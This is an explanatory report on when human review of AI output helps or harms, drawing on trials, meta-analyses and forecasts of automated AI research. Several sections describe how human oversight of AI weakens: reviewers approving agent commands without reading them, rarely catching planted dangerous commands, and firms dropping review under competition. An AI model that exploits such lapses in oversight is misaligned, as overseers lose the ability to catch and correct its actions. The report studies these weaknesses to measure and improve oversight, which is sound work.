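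The trial is only indirect evidence about human review, because participants did the tasks themselves and could use a chatbot. Nobody in the trial reviewed a finished AI answer to one of these tasks. In *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026) nevertheless describes the result as better models producing better work "until a human reviewer is added".

### Tasks, groups and grades

Merali recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They needed at least a year of professional experience and a salary above $40,000, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening, according to Merali's own summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*. Merali randomly assigned each participant either no AI or one of 13 models, from Llama-2 to GPT-5. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if human experts graded it 5 or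 higher.

The trial used nine tasks, each designed to take 20 to 60 minutes. Five were self-contained, such as choosing a steel supplier from a table of offers or planning a cosmetics company's response to a viral complaint. The other four required outside documents or software. One of these resembled review, because participants had to correct a junior analyst's report full of wrong figures. But Merali used only the five self-contained tasks to compare people against models working alone. Each model received the task text and answered once, and the same experts graded the answers.

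| | Model alone | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to above 6 | about 4.3 |

*Average grades out of 7 on the five self-contained tasks. People without AI averaged 3.52.*

People using either a weak or a strong model did better than people without AI. They also did better than the weak model working alone, but worse than the strong one. Models trained with ten times as much compute scored 0.51 points higher on their own, but the grades of the people who used them barely changed.

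AI saved little time on average. Among submissions that scored at least 2, people without AI took about 27 minutes per task and people with it took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Merali estimates that each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%.

The finding that stronger models didn't help people is uncertain because it rests on 167 submissions. Given the margin of error, ten times as much computing could have raised people's grades by up to 0.27 points, about half the gain of the models alone. Readers of Merali's summary also pointed out that the flat trend may depend on two outlying models. Still, if people's grades had really risen as fast as the models' grades, a gap this large between the two trends would appear less than 2% of the time.

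An earlier trial by Merali (2024) found no such ceiling. The 300 professional translators in the trial completed 1,800 tasks, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. People's finished work can therefore reflect at least some of a better model's quality, perhaps more easily when they know the work well.

### Why people might lower the quality of strong work

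Merali suggests people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and that they pull stronger work back towards their own level. Fuqua thinks reviewers in large organisations make work look like what they are used to by removing unfamiliar structure, softening direct judgements and adding caveats. The trial can't test either explanation, and Merali calls the mechanism unknown in the summary.

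Many participants may never have seen the model's best answer. The models working alone received the whole task, whereas a participant may have asked about only part of it. Anyone who pasted the full task into one of the strongest models and submitted the answer would probably have earned the bonus. Participants who did something else may not have recognised how good the answer was, or may have felt they should write their own.

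Time pressure could also have contributed, since people paid per task have a reason to finish quickly. Lack of evidence is a less likely explanation, because the text of the five tasks contained the necessary information. Missing evidence could matter more in research, where a reviewer may receive a report without its data.

The grading could also have favoured the models. Human experts graded the work, which avoids the risk that an AI judge prefers AI writing. But experts who follow a list of criteria may reward the complete, orderly answers that models tend to write, even where a client would prefer a shorter one.

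In a direct test, reviewers would receive finished drafts from weak and strong models, and experts would grade each draft before and after review without knowing which version they were reading. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) comes closer to this design. Beginners revised AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what a video shows. They filled obvious gaps but often kept subtle errors, such as a draft that put a circle around the centre of a neuron when the video showed it around another part. Some of their edits added details that nobody could verify.

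### When a combination beats either alone

The best-known evidence on people and AI working together is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's systems existed. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, an arrangement closer to a review checkpoint than Merali's trial. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

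The outcome depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, a checkpoint loses value as the agents become better than the reviewer at the task, unless the reviewer has information the agents lack.

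Human-AI combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Merali's tasks mostly involved writing, yet people using the strongest models did worse than those models did alone, so this advantage may have depended on AI being weaker at the time.

Later evidence points in the same direction overall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found that people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. That figure comes from the 171 results that included the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers audited only small samples. Combinations did better when people and AI handled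 different parts of a task, which suggests giving a reviewer the questions she can answer better than the agents instead of the whole report.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied to the 2024 analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers in that analysis included experiments that told participants the correct answers as they went along. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, it fell short by about 0.3. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Reviewers of research often lack such feedback because nobody tells them later which of their approvals were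 mistakes.

Conversation with the AI may also help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They estimate with a statistical model that working with GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one on 29% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6%. These estimates compare people working with GPT-4o to people working alone, so they don't show how often people spoil correct AI work. In a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice but couldn't discuss it, they did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

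*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that an AI system had sent to people because its confidence was low. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but did not significantly improve it when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for pipelines that call in a person when the AI is uncertain. Reviewers may be more useful in such cases if they answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's answers.

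Experts don't always make good use of a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

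### What an approval rate can hide

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or take a similar action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are probably routine, so users may be right to approve nearly all of them, but they may also be approving requests without reading them.

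The rejection rate alone can't show whether errors are rare or reviewers miss most of them. If reviewers never reject sound work, the share they reject equals the error rate, p, times the chance of catching an error, d. A 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of the work is bad and reviewers catch all of it, or that 30% is bad and they catch a tenth of it.

A team can tell these cases apart by planting errors, because it then knows how many there are. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why the automatic check would replace most approvals, and people may take less care in a test environment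 than with their own code. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive.

A small test is enough to identify a very inattentive reviewer. If a team hides 20 errors in a reviewer's normal work over several months, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will find about 12, and one who catches 10% will find about two. The second reviewer has about a 1% chance of finding six or more. The planted errors should resemble real ones and be rare, because a reviewer who expects errors checks more carefully.

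Wrong AI advice can mislead experienced professionals too. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training doesn't remove the problem. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from ChatGPT, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was correct.

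The same method works for research papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored perfectly. A fuller test would also include sound work and record how often the reviewer makes it worse.

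Edit and approval rates don't reliably show how much reviewers corrected. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors approved 74.4% of an AI's 3,617 draft messages unchanged. Their edit rate overstates how much they corrected, because many edits only removed an emoji or changed a word. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians accepted 93.3% of the messages to patients, some after editing. That rate understates how much they corrected, because they judged that 40% of the sections they reviewed needed changes that probably mattered clinically.

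### When a reviewer does net harm

The inequality for when a checkpoint pays needs another term if reviewers can spoil correct work. Let s be the chance that a reviewer spoils a sound piece, and suppose that spoiled work does as much harm as a missed error, M. The checkpoint then pays when

p × d × M > C + (1 − p) × s × M

Solving for p gives the error rate at which it breaks even:

p = (s + C/M) / (d + s)

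Below that rate, the checkpoint does net harm. The table keeps the delay, C, at 4.5 hours and assumes that the reviewer spoils 5% of correct work.

| Harm from an error that gets through (M) | Reviewer catches 60% of errors | Reviewer catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 31% | never pays |
| 100 hours | 15% | 63% |
| 1,000 hours | 8.4% | 36% |
| No limit | 7.7% | 33% |

*Error rate below which the checkpoint does net harm.*

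In the last row, the delay no longer matters. The attentive reviewer still does more harm than good if fewer than 7.7% of the pieces contain an error, because she spoils more sound pieces than she repairs flawed ones. For the inattentive reviewer, that threshold is 33%. Higher stakes can't lower these thresholds as long as spoiling a sound piece is as harmful as missing an error.

In the earlier example, 30% of the agents' designs have a serious flaw that would waste 100 hours. The lead's check saves 15 hours on average and takes 4.5. If she also spoils 5% of the sound designs, she loses another 3.5 hours, but the check is still worthwhile. If better agents cut the share of flawed designs to 10%, the same check, done just as carefully, saves 5 hours but loses 9.

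### Accountability and rare, severe harm

Some reviews have a purpose that quality grades don't measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and Fuqua points out that a control can reduce risk without improving the output. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* cites the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who say human verification provides, among other things, the capacity to "underwrite responsibility". A hospital or a regulator may want a named person to answer for a decision even if an AI system makes fewer mistakes.

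Rare, severe errors can also make review worthwhile, because they can do far more harm than a clumsy edit. Suppose an error that gets through wastes 10,000 hours, while a report spoiled by an edit takes only 5 hours to fix. With the same 4.5-hour delay, a reviewer who catches 10% of these errors is worth having if more than about one report in 210 contains one.

This benefit would hardly change an average grade. If one report in 200 contains a severe error and the reviewer catches a tenth of these errors, she catches one per 2,000 reports. Even if each catch raises a report's grade from 0 to 7, the average rises by only 0.0035 points. Merali's trial therefore can't show whether such a review is worthwhile. Despite its test results, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

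A reviewer who is there for these reasons still needs the time and evidence to find a serious problem. Otherwise, her signature offers little protection. She may not need to edit the work. If she can only approve or reject it, she can't spoil it by rewriting it, although each sound piece she rejects still causes delay and rework.

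## How forecasts of AI progress treat the remaining human steps

Some forecasters expect AI to make AI research hundreds of times faster within a few years. A speedup that large is possible only if people do almost none of the work. By Amdahl's law, if human steps on the critical path still take a fraction h of the original time, the speedup can't exceed 1/h. If those steps take 10% of the original time, research can be at most 10 times faster, and if they take 1%, at most 100 times faster.

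Time spent waiting for machines also limits how much automation speeds up research. A commenter gave an example in a discussion of the LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* Suppose the staff of an AI company spend half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If they write code ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of the old time, so output rises by about 80%. Even if coding took no time, output would only double. The calculation would be the same if the staff were waiting for a human reviewer instead of training runs.

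### The bet against Amdahl's law

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. They estimated how long each stage on the way to superintelligence would take if people did all the research with no extra computing, then divided these times by the speedup they expected from AI.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) summarises the median estimates of how long people would take to reach successive AI milestones. Going from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to one that outperforms the best human AI researchers would take 3.4 years. Reaching an AI vastly better than any researcher would take another 19 years, and superintelligence another 95.

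| AI available | Forecast speedup | Largest possible human share | Human hours left from a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 400 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 80 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

*Speedups from AI 2027, as Newman reports them. The last two columns follow from the 1/h limit.*

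The three stages add up to about 117 years of human research. They would take 1.8 years if each kind of AI worked at its forecast speedup until the next one arrived. The total would rise to 3 years if people still did 1% of the original work, and to more than 13 years if they still did 10%. These totals are rough because, as Newman acknowledges, the sum of several medians is generally not the median of the total.

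Newman argues that speedups as large as 2,000-fold are "only possible if acceleration is near universal". Besides running experiments, people in AI research collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In Newman's view, the slow parts of a process often start to matter when engineers try to make it just twice as fast, so even a small part that stayed slow would prevent a 2,000-fold speedup.

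The scenario had already addressed this objection. It argues that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets any faster, progress can more than double if AI chooses much better experiments, because each one then teaches the researchers more. Newman replies that many other activities can hold research up, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

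### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, replied that the milestones already cover the hardest steps. An AI counts as a superhuman researcher only if it outperforms people at whatever task would otherwise delay the research. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a milestone that covers more abilities may take longer to reach, so part of the objection now applies to the forecast's dates. Newman still found the highest speedups hard to believe, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of intuition.

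The discussion also included an example of how much speed alone can help. Suppose AI is no better than people at ten activities that together make up 1% of the work. If these activities take as long as before, they limit the overall speedup to 100 times. If AI does them as well as people but 30 times faster, the limit rises to 3,000 times. Greater speed doesn't help with activities that AI does too badly to produce usable results.

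Another reply is that people reorganise their work around whatever is slow. In the earlier example, a participant pointed out that much faster coders would find ways to wait less. Halving the wait would raise output to 3.3 times the old level instead of 1.8 times. A commenter on Newman's post compared this with flight. Evolution took millions of years to produce birds, but people built aeroplanes quickly because they used only methods that gave results within years. An AI might likewise avoid slow experiments and learn what it can from small models that train quickly.

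The human share of the work may also shrink with each generation of AI. If people start by doing half the work and each new generation halves their share, the limit on the speedup rises from 2 to 4 to 8 and passes 2,000 after ten generations.

### Steps that people keep by choice

All three replies concern work that AI can't yet do or that takes a long time. But a review checkpoint can remain even when AI could continue without it, because a company or government wants a person to decide.

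Greenblatt's reply doesn't apply to a required human approval. The milestones describe what an AI can do, and a company with a superhuman AI researcher can still require a person's signature before a large training run. Newman touched on this when he mentioned that full adoption might lag behind the arrival of AI that can do all the work, although he thought the lag might not matter inside an AI company.

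A human step that people keep by choice does not automatically shrink as AI improves. If a project needs 5 hours of machine time and a 4.5-hour review, the review takes up 47% of the total. If faster agents cut the machine time to half an hour, the same review takes up 90%. People may drop the review as they come to trust the agents, or because a competitor has dropped it. CSET expects competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they regard the loss of oversight as undesirable. A forecaster who assumes that human steps will disappear is therefore partly predicting what companies and governments will decide.

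Reorganising the work is a better response, since a reviewer can read one plan while the agents carry out another. But this saves little time when the next step depends on the reviewer's answer and the agents have nothing else of comparable value to do.

The argument about better experiments is also strong. If reviewers can approve ten experiments a week and AI doubles what researchers learn from each one, progress doubles without faster review. But if better experiments are also larger or harder to understand, each approval may take longer.

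### Five researchers on a company of copies

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies expected if all human limits disappeared. In interviews in March 2024, they imagined each person at their company replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original, which gave the company 900 times as much mental work. The copies ran on separate computing, and computing for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

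| Researcher | Speedup for the next 3 years of progress | Speedup for the next 10 years of progress | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 for 30 years of progress |
| 2 | – | – | 3.3 for 5 years |
| 3 | – | – | 20 for 60 years |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

*Calculated from the researchers' estimates of how long the same progress would take with the copies.*

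Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their company already had to wait for computers. None of the five expected 900 times the labour to produce more than a 20-fold speedup overall. With a 20-fold speedup, the remaining steps can take at most 5% of the original time, compared with up to half for a 2-fold speedup.

Nobody in the scenario waits for a human reviewer, but work still gets reviewed. One researcher warned that the AI copies might create work for each other by "having to review each other's pull requests", so that adding more copies could slow development.

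The researchers disagreed most about the value of judgment. Two expected better-designed experiments to speed up the experimental part of a project by 10% to 15%, while two others expected them to make it two to five times as fast. One suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing them well matters a lot. Another thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could, given how noisy the results are.

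The scenario gives every copy the skills of the person it replaces, so that person would make no better choices than her own copies. Someone who did choose better than the AI would be worth waiting for, if good choices are worth that much.

Five opinions are too few to establish a range. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They gave their estimates well before agents could do as much research as they can now.

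### How many researchers can work at once

A large population of AI researchers helps only if there is enough separate work for them. Trammell (2026), who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that forecasting models usually leave this out. Two factories make twice as many goods as one, he notes, but two teams that discover the same algorithm add no more than one team would. The usual models include diminishing returns, but still allow progress to become arbitrarily fast given enough researchers.

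Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps researchers divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that manages a team of agents. The scarcer input, researchers or parallelization technology, limits how fast research progresses.

Progress after full automation then depends on how quickly those means improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate only once. Trammell doesn't estimate which case is most likely and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and observing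 when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

Even perfectly coordinated agents have to wait for results that determine the next experiment. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting a day and building on the one before. A thousand agents can test a thousand variations in every round, but the project still takes ten days. If a person also takes half a day after each round to choose the direction, the project takes 15 days, no matter how many agents are added.

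Waiting for the person may still save time overall. If her choices reduce the number of rounds from ten to six, the project takes nine days and finishes sooner than it would without her. Her judgment is most valuable when it reduces the number of rounds, because extra agents can already explore more options within a round. Trammell treats "research taste" as a separate way for AI to speed up research, so AI could eventually take over this role too.

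Human reviewers may also help because their judgment is independent of the agents'. Trammell notes that copies of one model share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A reviewer who thinks differently could see an option that all the agents overlook, although training could eventually make teams of agents more varied than teams of people.

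### When agents run out of easy improvements

Agents may also be much better at some discoveries than at others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. Agents pick cheaply and quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach every branch. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

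apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the numbers of apples they find per unit of spending. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it does not affect the high apples.

The cheapest plan is to spend on agents first and then switch to people. If agents can reach 60% of the possible improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money, the switch comes when agents have found about 93% of the improvements within their reach, or 56% of the total. After that, all spending goes to people until a better model arrives.

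Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, cite a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants set 77 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each, while a new training method that people devised saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could improve well-studied algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere in the same text they say around a month. On either estimate, running the agent a second time does not double the gain.

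The evidence is already old, and models have since settled much deeper problems, including VP ≠ VNP, for which Scott Aaronson reported AI-written proofs in November 2026. This fits the apple model, in which each generation of agents reaches higher than the last. Progress sustains itself without people if the improvements one generation finds raise the next generation's reach enough, which depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' current reach.

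In the model, human time is highly valuable as long as some improvements remain out of the agents' reach. If researchers spend half their hours checking the agents' small improvements, they have only half as much time to look for the difficult ones. The cost of a check, C, therefore includes the discoveries that the reviewer would otherwise have made. This favours using automatic tests for easy improvements, whose value a program can usually measure, and saving human attention for choices that no test can settle.

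### What the CSET workshop concluded

Newman, Greenblatt and AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen contributed to the report on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. The participants disagreed on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, but they broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it.

The report describes several ways automation could develop. AI could take over a growing share of research, and its improvements could compound or run out early. Some activities could resist automation and limit the pace of the rest, as in Amdahl's law. The work could also keep expanding, with researchers finding new tasks that AI can't yet do as soon as it masters the old ones. In that case, progress could be very fast while people remained central to it, because their share of the work would not shrink.

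In each of these accounts, people stay involved because AI can't do something. None includes a human step that a company keeps on purpose, although the report warns that automation would leave less time for human review and produce fewer results that people can understand.

The workshop also concluded that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, observers could disagree about whether this is a lasting limit or a software problem that will soon be fixed. If AI automates more tasks each year, they could disagree about whether the rest will follow or only the easy tasks have been automated. Records of human review are ambiguous too, since interventions could fall because agents need less help or because nobody has time to check their work.

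### Measuring the human share

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that could reduce this ambiguity. They are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight automated research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

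One measure would use software to record how researchers divide their time between writing code, designing experiments, reviewing AI output and other work. Another would track defects in AI-written code, analyses and logs, and compare them according to how closely people had reviewed the work. Companies would also keep lists of what AI systems may do without human approval.

The first two measures would give a team much of the information it needs to decide whether a checkpoint is worthwhile. The time records give the hands-on part of C. Defects found during and after review help estimate the error rate, p, and the chance of catching an error, d, and their severity gives some idea of M. Chan and colleagues rate time tracking as moderately feasible and defect tracking as harder, because people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis and may discover it only years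 later.

Comparing defects by level of review can mislead, because teams tend to review risky work most closely. Closely reviewed work could then have more defects than work nobody read, even if the reviewers were excellent. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which of several similar outputs get a full review.

The time records would also leave out the hours a plan waits for review. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to existing approval procedures for decisions such as launching a training run. The survey could easily also record when the agents stopped and resumed.

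### Sign-offs that are meant to take time

So far, this report has treated delay as a drawback. But a government might want to slow development so that people have time to understand each new system before the next one arrives. For example, a law could require a two-week sign-off in every development cycle and prohibit work on the next model until the sign-off was complete.

| Length of cycle | Length with sign-off | Cycles per year without it | Cycles per year with it | Loss of pace |
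|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 weeks | 2 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 1 month | 6.3 weeks | 12 | 8.2 | 32% |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 52 | 17.3 | 67% |

*Effect of a two-week sign-off that stops all other development.*

A required two-week sign-off hardly affects today's slower projects, but it could slow them considerably if AI speeds up the rest of the work. A company that cut its development cycle from six months to one would develop models 6 times as fast without the sign-off, but 4.1 times as fast if the sign-off were introduced at the same time. With the sign-off, the speedup could never exceed 13 times, however fast the company's AI became, because the original 26-week cycle is 13 times as long as the sign-off alone.

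The effect is much smaller if the company can begin the next model during the sign-off. Each model then comes out two weeks later, which gives the public more time to prepare for it, but the company still produces 12 a year.

The main argument for a deliberate delay is that institutions don't speed up when research does. Chan and colleagues note that governments and societies already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster progress could leave them less prepared. Clymer, Duan and colleagues, whom CSET cites, name the loss of time to deal with new abilities as one of the two main dangers of automated AI research. One researcher Forethought interviewed was glad that limits on computing power might slow progress, because rapid improvement through software alone "just sounds terrifying". If those limits turn out to be weak, a required sign-off could provide some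 of the same delay.

None of them argues for a fixed two-week wait. Chan and colleagues say only that policymakers may have to decide on a minimum level of human involvement, and they give several reasons against a hasty rule. Oversight can cost money and slow useful research. A delay would also postpone AI's benefits, including defences against cyberattacks. Governments under time pressure, they warn, may adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. CSET's workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations, and its report notes that a US law wouldn't reach developers in some countries.

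Companies could also weaken the rule by developing fewer, larger models. With monthly cycles, a company would spend about 16 weeks of the year waiting for sign-offs. If it developed four larger models a year instead, it would wait only eight weeks, but each sign-off would have to cover about two and a half times as much development work.

The effect of a required sign-off also depends on when it applies. CSET reports that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A sign-off required only before public release would therefore delay people outside the company without slowing that research.
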